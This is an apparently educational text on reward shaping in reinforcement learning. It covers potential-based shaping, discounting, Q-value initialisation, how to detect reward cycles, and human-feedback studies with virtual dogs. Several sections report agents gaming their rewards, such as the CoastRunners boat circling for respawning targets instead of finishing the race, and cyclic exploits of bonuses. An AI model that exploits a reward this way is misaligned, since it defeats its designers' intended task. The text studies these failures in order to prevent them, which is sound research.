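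When runs never end, the guarantee requires a bounded potential. Every potential is bounded on a finite set of states, but a potential can grow without limit in a corridor that continues to the right forever. For example, Φ could be 1 on square 0 and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 per square. With a discount factor of 0.9, each move right then gives a shaping reward of 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0, so an agent that starts on square 0 and walks right forever gets a shaping total of 0. An agent that paces near the start forever gets −1. Shaping therefore favors walking right by 1 point, because the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it.

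The γ in the shaping term must also be the discount factor the agent trains with, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) specifies. The last row of the table shows the effect of omitting γ. Moves between squares 1 and 2 now give rewards of +1 and −1, which cancel in a plain sum, but the agent discounts the later loss, so each round trip is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Pacing forever totals 0.53, while walking to the goal totals −0.8. If the reward at the goal were only 1, pacing would be the best policy.

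Splitting the term shows where the extra reward comes from:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is proper potential-based shaping. The remaining term rewards the agent at every step for arriving in a state with a high potential. A discount factor closer to 1 makes each of these rewards smaller, but it also gives later ones more weight in the total. With γ = 0.99, the total reward is still about 0.50 for pacing and −0.98 for walking to the goal.

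A progress term fitted to a judge's preferences also lacks the γ. In the corridor, walking to the goal happens to remain better than pacing, thanks to the judge's rating of the goal. If Φ(goal) stays at 3 and the γ is missing, walking there totals 1.9, much more than pacing earns. The task has still changed, because the agent now earns extra reward for spending time in states the judge likes.

The unknown constant in a learned reward can also be treated as potential-based shaping. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), except at terminal states. In the corridor, adding 2 to every move made pacing better than finishing. That constant corresponds to a potential of −20, so with Φ(goal) = 0, the last move should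 gain 0 + 20 = 20, for a total reward of 30. It gained only 2, for a total of 12, which is why pacing came out ahead. With the full 20, walking straight to the goal from square 0 would return 28.1 and pacing would return 20, the same difference of 8.1 as in the original task.

### Speed and path of learning

The theorem concerns policies that are optimal once learning is over. It does not cover how quickly an agent finds such a policy or how the agent behaves while learning, although designers usually add a shaping term to speed up learning.

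In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) analysed how shaping affects learning in Q-learning and related algorithms. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s.

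Suppose both learners move from square 1 to square 2 in the corridor, where the task reward is 0. The shaped learner starts with estimates of zero, so its error is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.8. The other learner starts with estimates of 1 on square 1 and 2 on square 2, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Both correct their estimate by the same amount. Wiewiora proves by induction that their corrections remain equal at every later step, as long as they have the same experiences.

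The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimated values of a state's actions. This is true of taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so except for an occasional random action (ε-greedy), and picking actions with probabilities that rise with their estimates (softmax). With any of these, the two learners behave identically. For a learner with a table, potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to a first guess at the values, which experience later corrects. Wiewiora concludes that one might as well enter the guess directly. This is harder with a neural network, which has no table to fill in.

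The ideal potential is V\*. Each action's average shaped reward is then its optimal advantage. This is zero for the best action, so an agent could recognise that action by looking only one step ahead. In practice, people use rough estimates of V\*, and a good estimate can help a great deal. In a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a version with flags to collect in order, they based the estimate on the number of flags already collected.

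A very poor potential can slow convergence and misdirect exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent whose value estimates start below the true values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal once. If the estimates start above the true values and transitions are deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to the others.

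Starting with estimates that are too high can also slow learning, even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid with V\* as the potential. When all estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Estimates of 1 make the agent try all actions before it settles on the best ones it has found, while estimates of −1 can make it settle on the first poor action it tries. With estimates starting at zero, the agent improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, because actions it had never tried looked as good as the best ones. A nonzero start within 0.01 of zero removed this problem.

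The researchers trace this to a threshold. If all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, rewards for steps toward the goal are above this threshold and rewards for steps away from the goal are below it. Many potentials make this impossible. In a corridor of 20 squares with Φ equal to the square number and γ = 0.9, moving from square 12 to square 13 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 13 − 12 = −0.3, so an agent that starts with estimates of zero lowers its estimate for a step that makes progress. If Φ is instead minus the distance to the goal, moving away from the goal earns a positive reward at distances above 9. Neither potential changes the optimal policy, but the agent's early exploration goes the wrong way.

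Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. If b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the task's ordinary reward per step, Q₀ and r cancel out in the comparison. The shift does not change the judge's ranking of states or require changing a neural network's starting values.

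The shift works less well at the end of an episode, because the terminal potential must stay at zero. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at zero, the shift adds 100 to the reward for any move that ends the episode, good or bad. Early in training, the agent may then seek out whichever ending it has found first. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which ending the agent reaches.

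Shaping can affect other kinds of learner differently. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) reports earlier work in which certain forms of shaping provably speed up learners that build a model of their environment. For learners that use ε-greedy exploration, it attributes the effect to how optimistic the starting estimates are relative to the potential.

### Using a learned score as the potential

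Policy invariance means that shaping preserves the optimal policies of a task reward R, so it requires an R. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the guarantee applies when a term is added to a task reward and does not carry over to methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the learned reward replaces it. In the corridor without the 10 points at the goal, everything an agent can do from square 1 returns −1, including walking to the goal and pacing forever. If a judge gives credit only for progress, turning that credit into correct potential-based shaping removes both the incentive to go in circles and the incentive to finish.

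The safe arrangement is to keep a separate reward for success and use the learned score only as a potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026) do this for simulated robots in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from the robot's runs and picks the one closer to the goal, and the usual preference formula turns these choices into a score for each image. The researchers map the score to the range 0 to 0.9 and set it to zero in terminal states. Reaching the goal therefore always gives a reward of at least 0.1, even after the last step subtracts the credit for progress.

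Müller and Kudenko also retrain the score during training, which requires an extension of the 1999 theorem to potentials that change over time. In their experiments, agents learned faster with shaping than without it, even though small models make more labelling mistakes than large ones. They argue that such mistakes can only reduce the gain in speed, whereas the same mistakes in a learned reward could change what the agent learns to do. This is true of the optimal policy, but training runs have a limited budget, and an agent that learns too slowly may still have a poor policy at the end.

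## When repeating a cycle pays more than finishing

Agents repeated cycles for reward long before researchers fitted reward functions to human judgements. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's slides on Ng and colleagues, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and the researchers recognised that their reward function encouraged this. The agent earns reward on about half of each circle, while it heads towards the goal, and loses nothing on the other half.

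Retellings sometimes give a different cause for the circling. Lecture slides from Brown University describe the extra reward as a reward for staying balanced, and suggest that the agent may circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be a different mistake, because the agent would collect a reward for staying upright whatever path it took. The same slides describe a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring goals. The rewards it accumulates by touching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

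OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a third case, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route, not directly from progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

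DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which can happen when a shaping reward is not potential-based. Ng and colleagues had already explained several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping the same way. This explanation fits the bicycle better than the boat. OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing the boat race, so the targets had replaced the task's reward rather than adding to it.

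OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. That is plausible if the person watches a whole lap, but in a clip of one or two seconds, a boat that hits a target may look like it is doing well.

### The value of one lap

A reward cycle is a sequence of n steps that goes from state s₀ through s₁, s₂, …, sₙ₋₁ and back to s₀, with a positive sum of rewards r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁. Its mean reward is that sum divided by n. "State" here means the complete state. For the boat, this includes the targets, so the boat completes a cycle only when both it and the targets are back in their starting state.

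An agent that discounts later rewards values one lap at

L = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

The next lap starts n steps later and is worth γⁿL, the one after that γ²ⁿL, and so on. Repeating the cycle forever is therefore worth L/(1 − γⁿ). Let F be the best return the agent can get from s₀ by finishing the task. Repeating is better than finishing when

L/(1 − γⁿ) > F, or equivalently L > (1 − γⁿ)F

The right-hand side of the second form is the value the agent loses by finishing one lap later. The same inequality therefore determines whether doing one lap and then finishing, which is worth L + γⁿF, is better than finishing immediately. If it is, the agent faces the same choice with the same future rewards each time it returns to s₀, so it keeps doing laps and never finishes.

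In the corridor, suppose the agent gets 1 for each step towards the goal, 0 for each step back, and another 10 for reaching the goal on square 3. From square 1, the lap 1→2→1 gives 1 and then 0, so L = 1 and n = 2. Repeating the lap forever is worth 1/(1 − γ²). Walking to the goal gives 1 on the first move and 11 on the second, so it is worth 1 + 11γ. The two are equal when 11γ² + γ − 11 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.956, and repeating the lap is worth more when γ is above that value.

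The agent should pace when γ is above that value and finish when γ is below it, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 11.9 and pacing is worth 50.3. The same threshold applies on square 2, where the agent should turn back if γ is above it, even though the goal is one move away. If 1 − γ is read as the chance that the run stops at each step, pacing is the better choice when the expected length of the run is more than about 23 steps.

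A larger goal reward raises the discount factor above which the agent should never finish, but no fixed reward raises it to 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss from postponing the finish shrinks to zero, while a positive cycle still gives its full sum of rewards. With γ = 0.99, the goal reward must exceed 48.7 to make finishing better, and with γ = 0.999 it must be almost 499. The required reward grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), because the value of a steady stream of rewards grows at that rate.

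Klassen's slides on Ng and colleagues show the extreme case of no discounting. In a short chain of states, every ordinary move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move makes a step forward worth +2 and leaves a step back at −1, so a round trip gains 1. An agent that keeps moving back and forth will eventually collect more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Deducting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

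Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reduced the bicycle problem to a 20-by-20 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and every move right or down gives a bonus of 1. An episode ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps. The researchers ran 50 agents for 100 episodes each, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents with the plain bonus got worse during training because they learned to repeat a cycle instead of heading for the goal.

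*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) rebuilds the same grid and gives the goal's reward as 1. A direct route of about 40 moves, each with its bonus, is worth about 33, while moving right and left forever is worth more, about 50. There may be an even better cycle, because the bonus depends on the action and not on whether the agent moves. If a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is, an agent at the right-hand edge can keep choosing "right" and collect 1 at every step, which is worth 100.

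A reward cycle is harmful only if the task is supposed to end. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for as long as possible. Their bonus rewarded pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. It did much less damage there than on the grid, because an agent that repeats a cycle also keeps the pole up. The bonus still altered the optimal policy, because an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright never earns it and would do better to let the pole sway.

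### Five scores for the same lap

How much an agent gains by pacing back and forth depends mostly on how much it loses when it steps back. The table compares five progress scores on the cycle 1→2→1. Φ is the number of the square, and γ is 0.99. The last two columns assume the agent starts on square 1, and they include the task's reward of 10 at the goal. The goal has Φ = 3, except in the discount-corrected row, where Φ must be 0. The optimal advantage already accounts for the reward of 10, so the table doesn't add it again.

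| Score for a step from s to s′ | 1→2 | 2→1 | Sum of one lap | Pace forever | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress level, Φ(s′) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 150.3 | 14.9 |
| Increases only, the larger of 0 and Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50.3 | 11.9 |
| Plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 11.9 |
| Discount-corrected difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.98 | −1.01 | −0.03 | −1 | 8.9 |
| Optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) | 0 | −0.199 | −0.199 | −9.9 | 0 |

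The progress level rewards the agent for being in a good state, whether or not it is getting closer to the goal. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on where zero lies on the scale. If we subtract 3 from every Φ, so that it becomes minus the distance to the goal, pacing is worth about −150 and finishing is worth 8.9, so the agent does better to finish quickly. A judge's ratings rank states but seldom have a natural zero, so a designer who uses them directly as a reward may get an agent that paces or one that finishes.

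When the score counts only increases in Φ, it depends on changes rather than absolute values, so the zero point no longer matters. However, steps back carry no penalty. A judge who deducts less for losing ground than they credited for gaining it falls between this row and the next. Suppose the penalty for a step back is a fraction κ of the reward for a step forward. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, finishing is better than pacing when κ is above about 0.77. This threshold gets closer to 1 as the discount factor does.

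The plain difference charges for steps back in full, so every lap sums to zero, and the 0.5 for pacing comes only from the missing γ. An agent that enters the same lap at square 2 loses first and gets −0.5. This leftover can't grow the way the income from the first two scores does. Written out, the discounted total of the plain difference is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so everything after −Φ(s₀) is a weighted average of the potentials the agent passes through. That average cannot exceed the highest potential, so the agent gets at most the highest Φ minus Φ(s₀), however long it paces. Leaving out the discount correction can therefore change the agent's choice when two options have similar returns, but a large enough reward for finishing outweighs this effect at every discount factor.

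The last two scores preserve the original task's difference in value between finishing and pacing. In both rows, finishing is worth 9.9 more than pacing, which is also the value of finishing from square 1 without a progress score. With the exact optimal advantage, the agent loses nothing when it moves toward the goal and 0.199 each time it turns back. If it paces forever, those losses add up to the value it gives up by not finishing.

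### The only neutral scores

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *ViStep-RL* which scores sum to zero on every lap. They train an agent that uses software tools to look through a series of images, stores what it finds and then answers a question. A program divides each task into subgoals and checks after every action which ones the agent has established with evidence. Progress is a number between 0 and 1, close to the share of subgoals established.

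Consider a reward F(φ, ψ) that depends only on the progress before a step, φ, and the progress after it, ψ. Chen and colleagues call F loop-neutral if its values add up to zero along every closed sequence, meaning every sequence of progress numbers that ends on the number it started from. Their theorem states that F is loop-neutral exactly when there is a function h such that

F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

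If F has this form, its sum along a closed sequence is zero by the same cancellation that removes the intermediate potentials in potential-based shaping. For the converse, suppose that F is loop-neutral, and let h(x) be F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x in one step. The proof then needs three short loops:

- The loop 0→0 gives F(0, 0) = 0, so h(0) = 0.
- The loop 0→x→0 gives h(x) + F(x, 0) = 0, so falling from x back to nothing must cost exactly h(x).
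- The loop 0→φ→ψ→0 gives h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0, which rearranges to F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

The function h can be curved. With h(x) = x², for example, the second half of a task earns three times as much reward as the first half, and the agent loses the same amounts if it slips back. Chen and colleagues use the linear function h(x) = x.

The theorem assumes that progress can jump from any number to any other. Real environments allow only some moves, but a similar argument works with states in place of numbers if the agent can get from some reference state to every other state and back. Let h(s) be the total reward along a route from the reference state to s. Any two routes to s must have the same total, because each forms a closed loop with the same return route. The reward for a step from s to s′ is then h(s′) − h(s).

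Checking that a reward sums to zero on every cycle does not rule out problems at the end of an episode. An agent never leaves a terminal state, so the step into it belongs to no cycle. The reward can therefore pass the check and still favor ending the episode in one place over another by any amount. Grześ describes a case in which a high potential at a worthless terminal state draws the agent there.

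The sums in the theorem are also undiscounted, which suits Chen and colleagues, whose agent has a limited number of actions and adds up its rewards without a discount. Apart from deductions for errors, the agent's total reward is its final progress. Unlike potential-based shaping, their method has no separate reward for success and does not set the potential to zero at the end, so the agent keeps its credit for progress. It can reach the maximum of 1 only by completing every subgoal, including the answer, without an error. If α is the answer's share of the total, an agent that never gives a correct, supported answer ends with at most 1 − α.

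A cumulative reward gives the agent its current progress level after every action, so an agent that stays at level φ earns φ again each time. For example, a task might have ten equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is the answer, and a limit of 32 actions. An agent that completes the other nine subgoals with its first action and never answers earns 32 × 0.9 = 28.8. An agent that makes steady progress and answers correctly on its last action earns only 16.5. The difference reward, which is the change in progress level, gives the first agent at most 0.9 and the second exactly 1.

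This comparison is somewhat unfair to the cumulative reward, because the agent that fails is also much faster. A fast agent that answers on its second action and keeps collecting 1 per action until the limit would earn 0.9 + 31 = 31.9, more than it would by stalling. If the answer ends the run, the same agent earns only 1.9. The level reward therefore discourages answering mainly when an answer stops further reward, as in the corridor. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, agents trained on differences completed more tasks than agents trained on the cumulative reward.

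The subgoals depend on one another, which would make a reward for increases alone especially easy to exploit. If a stored record becomes invalid, the program withdraws credit for that record and for every subgoal that relies on it. Suppose one of ten subgoals is to store a record, and three others rely on it. Losing the record lowers progress by 0.4, and restoring it and the evidence that cites it raises progress by 0.4 again. If only increases were rewarded, an agent that can spoil and repair its own records would earn 0.4 each time it repeated this cycle. When the reward also counts decreases, the cycle earns nothing, and any errors the agent makes along the way still reduce its reward.

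Mistakes in measuring progress have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues show that if the measured level is never off by more than ε, the total of the differences is off by at most 2ε, because every error except the first and the last cancels. The total of the levels can be off by ε at every step. A score for increases alone has a worse problem, because it counts each upward fluctuation in the estimate and ignores each downward one. If the estimate for a motionless agent alternates between 0.50 and 0.52, the agent earns 0.02 every second step without even having to move away from the goal and back.

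### Time limits and chance

In an endless run, the discount factor determines how many laps count, and in a finite run the time limit does. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent starts on square 1 of the corridor with 100 moves left, again earning 1 for each step towards the goal and 10 for reaching it. Walking straight to the goal earns 12, while pacing back and forth until time runs out earns 50. The best plan is to pace for 98 moves and then walk to the goal, which earns 49 + 12 = 61.

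Only an agent that knows how much time is left can follow that plan. An agent that always makes the same move on a given square must either walk to the goal or pace throughout, and pacing earns more reward whenever the limit is above 24 moves. With the same reward, an evaluator who looks only at whether the agent finished would see a 100% success rate for the agent with a clock and 0% for the one without. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, make the general point that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

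When moves have random outcomes, the agent can't be sure of repeating the same sequence of states, so the sum of one particular loop no longer settles the matter. The useful quantity is the average reward per step that a policy earns in the long run. If the agent keeps coming back to some state, this average is

(expected reward between two visits) / (expected number of steps between two visits)

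With no randomness, the long-run average reward per step is the mean over the cycle. Suppose each move in the corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A lap between squares 1 and 2 now takes 2.5 steps on average and still gives a reward of 1, so the long-run average falls from 0.5 to 0.4. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the return is roughly this average divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 it is about 40, compared with about 11.8 for heading to the goal.

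Accidents can also end the run. If each lap has a probability q of ending it, the agent starts only 1/q laps on average, and the risk works like additional discounting. A cycle next to a cliff, or next to a goal the agent might reach by accident, is therefore less attractive than one in an empty lagoon.

The plain difference stays neutral under random transitions. After n steps its undiscounted total is Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which can't exceed the range of Φ, so the average per step goes to zero whatever the agent does and whichever random transitions occur. If only increases are scored, an agent can earn reward from randomness alone. For example, if wind pushes a drifting boat back and forth, the boat collects a reward for each push towards the goal and loses nothing for the pushes away from it, so its average reward is positive even if it never steers.

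### Searching for the most profitable cycle

If a designer can list all the states of an environment and the moves between them, they can check with a short computation whether a reward function contains a cycle worth repeating. Suppose moves are deterministic and there are N non-terminal states. If we subtract a number λ from the reward of every move, the new rewards in a cycle have a positive sum exactly when the mean of the original rewards was above λ.

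To test for such a cycle, the designer starts with a total of 0 for every state and goes through all the moves repeatedly. Whenever the total of s plus the adjusted reward for moving to s′ exceeds the total of s′, the designer raises the total of s′ to that sum. If no cycle has a positive sum, the best route to a state need not visit any state twice, so it has at most N − 1 moves and the totals stop rising after N − 1 rounds. If some total still rises in round N, there is a positive cycle, and tracing the moves backwards from that state leads to it. The designer then raises λ if the test found a positive cycle and lowers it if not, and repeats the test until the highest mean is known precisely enough.

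If a step right earns 1 and a step left earns 0, subtracting λ = 0.4 from each reward leaves 0.6 and −0.4, so a lap of one step each way sums to +0.2. Subtracting λ = 0.6 leaves 0.4 and −0.6, and the lap sums to −0.2. The search over λ converges to 0.5, the lap's mean reward per step.

Karp's algorithm from 1978 finds the answer without trial values of λ. Pick a starting state from which the agent can reach all the others. Let Dₖ(v) be the highest total reward on any route of exactly k moves from there to state v. The highest mean is

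max over v of { min over k < N of [D_N(v) − Dₖ(v)] / (N − k) }

where k covers only the route lengths that reach v. The corridor has three squares before the goal, so N = 3. Starting from square 0, the best route of one move to square 1 earns 1 and the best route of three moves to square 1 earns 2. The formula gives (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

When transitions are random, the designer searches for the policy with the highest long-run average reward instead of searching over cycles. Linear programming can solve this standard optimisation problem.

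A positive mean reward around a cycle is only a warning, because finishing may still be worth more. In an environment with few enough states to list, the designer can compute the optimal policy for the learned reward and check whether it ever finishes. Searching for the cycle with the highest mean is more useful when the discount factor is not yet fixed or is very close to 1. Problems can still occur when the mean is zero or less, as pacing under the plain difference showed.

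In a reward fitted to human preferences, the unknown constant shifts the mean reward of every cycle by the same amount. Comparisons between segments of equal length can therefore show which of two cycles has the higher mean, but not whether either mean is above zero, the reward per step after finishing. A designer can still use the search to find which cycle an agent will repeat, if it repeats any, and how large the constant must be for the agent to start.

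Most environments of practical interest have too many states to list. Wang and colleagues use a cruder test that needs only a short trial run. They had a language model write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and goals. One of two recurring faults was excessive accumulation of bonuses, which they call reward flooding. Their test raises a warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes. They call this a heuristic, not proof that the agent is exploiting the reward. The test also gave false alarms on simulated running, a task with plentiful rewards and no finish line, where an agent that runs well earns a high return without recording a "success".

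### Bonuses that an agent can collect only once

A reward cycle requires a reward that the agent can collect more than once. CoastRunners made a cycle possible because its targets reappeared after the boat knocked them down. If they had not, the boat would have run out of points in the lagoon and had to go further along the course to earn more.

The grid worlds of Wang and colleagues show the same distinction within a reward function. An agent there can pick up a key and drop it again. If every pick-up earns 0.2, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 10 at their discount factor of 0.99. But their reward functions can store information throughout an episode, so a function can record that it has already rewarded the first pick-up and give nothing for later ones. Because this record is part of the complete state, an agent that drops the key and picks it up again returns to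 the same position but not to the state in which the bonus was still available, so the cycle no longer exists. The usual learned reward depends only on the current step and has no such record.

As Wang and colleagues point out, a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the agent starts on square 1 of the corridor, with a reward of 10 at the goal and a one-time bonus on square 0, behind the agent. At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth 9.9. Going to square 0 first delays the goal by two moves and reduces its value to 9.7. If the bonus is above about 0.2, the best policy is therefore to take the detour once and then go to the goal.

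A one-time bonus can also change where the agent ends up. Suppose a building has one exit with a reward of 10 and another with a reward of 5, and a one-time bonus of 6 lies on the way to the second exit. If the agent has no time to go back to the first exit, it takes the bonus and leaves by the second, for a total of 11 rather than 10. A search for cycles would not detect this problem because the agent's path contains none.

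The damage from one-time bonuses has a limit, though. If together they can add at most B to the agent's return, the best policy with the bonuses falls short of the best policy for the original task by at most B. If it fell short by more, the agent would get a higher return from the original task's best policy, even without collecting any bonuses. A designer can therefore limit the damage by keeping one-time bonuses small compared with the differences that matter in the task. A bonus of b that the agent can collect on every lap of n steps adds up to as much as b/(1 − γⁿ), so the designer must account for the discount factor when choosing b. Without discounting, the total has no limit, however small the bonus is.

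Potential-based shaping removes even the limited distortion. The designer assigns a potential of b to every state in which the agent has passed the milestone, and sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode. The agent then receives γb at the milestone, loses (1 − γ)b on each later step, and loses b on the last one. These amounts add to zero when discounted to the moment of the milestone.

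## Reward cycles measured in human praise and punishment

In the bicycle and boat examples, programmers chose the rule that made circling worthwhile. A person who praises or scolds an agent as it moves also gives each step a numerical reward, and those rewards can add up to more than zero along a route that leads back to its start. Two groups of researchers, one running psychology experiments on how people teach and the other training agents on people's feedback, each found these reward cycles in the feedback of most of their participants.

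### The dog and the garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path up the left side and along the top to enter a house in the top right corner. It should stay out of the other four tiles, which are a garden. The correct moves are therefore up, up, right, right.

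The dog can also circle back to its starting tile by making the first three correct moves, turning down into the garden, going down once more, and stepping left out of the garden. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every good move and −1 for every bad one. The three moves on the path and the move out of the garden are good, while the two moves into and through the garden are bad, so each lap earns +2. A dog that tries to maximize reward may then do better to repeat the lap than to enter the house. A teacher who foresees this can prevent it by praising less on the path or punishing more in the garden.

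In the first experiment, 39 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk gave feedback on each of the 24 possible moves on the grid. Each move came from a different dog, so people could not judge a dog by what it had done before. They answered on a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The instructions described the two sides as balanced. Each person's answers for the six moves of the lap added up to +1.20 on average, and the sum was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

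This calculation assumes that slider positions can be added like rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) also looked for cycles without adding up numbers, using people's answers about which sequences of feedback a dog would like. For example, 35 of the 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. A lap through the garden counted as a cycle if the person's feedback on it matched a sequence they thought a dog would like. A walk back and forth between two path tiles counted if the person had rewarded both moves. By this test, too, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one cycle.

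Mixing shocks with scoldings on one slider might have confused people about whether they were giving the dog incentives or communicating with it. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a slider with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only verbal feedback. Cycles appeared for 36 of the 40 people who gave physical feedback and 35 of the 40 who gave verbal feedback.

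Feedback that is balanced overall can still create reward cycles, because an agent can choose a route on which approved moves are more common than usual. In the first experiment, the feedback averaged −0.03 over all people and all 24 moves, which is not significantly different from zero. The lap produced a positive total reward because people approved of four of its six moves.

The researchers also grouped people by the similarity of their feedback. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any step on the path, even one away from the house, and the remaining 5 fitted neither pattern. (With a different measure of similarity, the 2019 analysis put 15, 16 and 8 people in these groups.) The second group's feedback created a simpler cycle that earned more reward, because a dog could walk back and forth on the path and be rewarded at every step. Most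 of this group had understood the task, as 12 of the 17 had mentioned going to the house when they described it beforehand. Only one of the 39 people gave feedback that suited a dog trying to maximise its rewards.

### Praise for a dog that has learned

In the second experiment of 2015, most people still gave a dog net reward for walking in a cycle after it seemed to have learned the way, because they reduced their praise for correct moves but did not stop giving it. The 37 participants trained a single dog over eight "game days". They expected a bonus that depended on how well the dog would later do by itself, but the dog followed a script. It improved over the first five days, walked perfectly on the next two, and made the six-move lap on the last. The lap earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. People had noticed the improvement, because their daily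 ratings of the dog's ability closely followed the error rate in the script.

The 2019 article adds a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog walked perfectly for seven days before it made the lap. The sum then averaged +0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so the result does not show that the lap still earned a net reward. People still gave about 0.43 on the slider's scale for each correct move on the path before the last one. Ho and colleagues point out that they tested only this lap and that other cycles may have remained.

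The decline in praise is consistent with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a step by comparing it with the learner's past performance. A fitted reward function without memory would average the early and late praise, so it could still reward the cycle after the teacher had stopped praising it.

In both versions the dog made the lap only once, so people could not react to a dog that kept circling. In a third set of experiments, people taught programs that did learn from their feedback and appeared on screen as dogs or preschool children. Some programs maximised the sum of their rewards, while others treated each reward as a sign that a move was correct. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets of experiments that people are strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments to communicate.

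### Trainers who reward more than they punish

These studies used tiny grids, and agents learned from the feedback only in the third set of experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested agents that do learn from feedback. It used TAMER, a method that fits a function to the rewards a person gives for each state and action. An ordinary TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores any later rewards, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

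Knox and Stone first looked at the records of 46 people who had trained such agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game rewarded more than they punished. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave positive reward more often than negative during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst.

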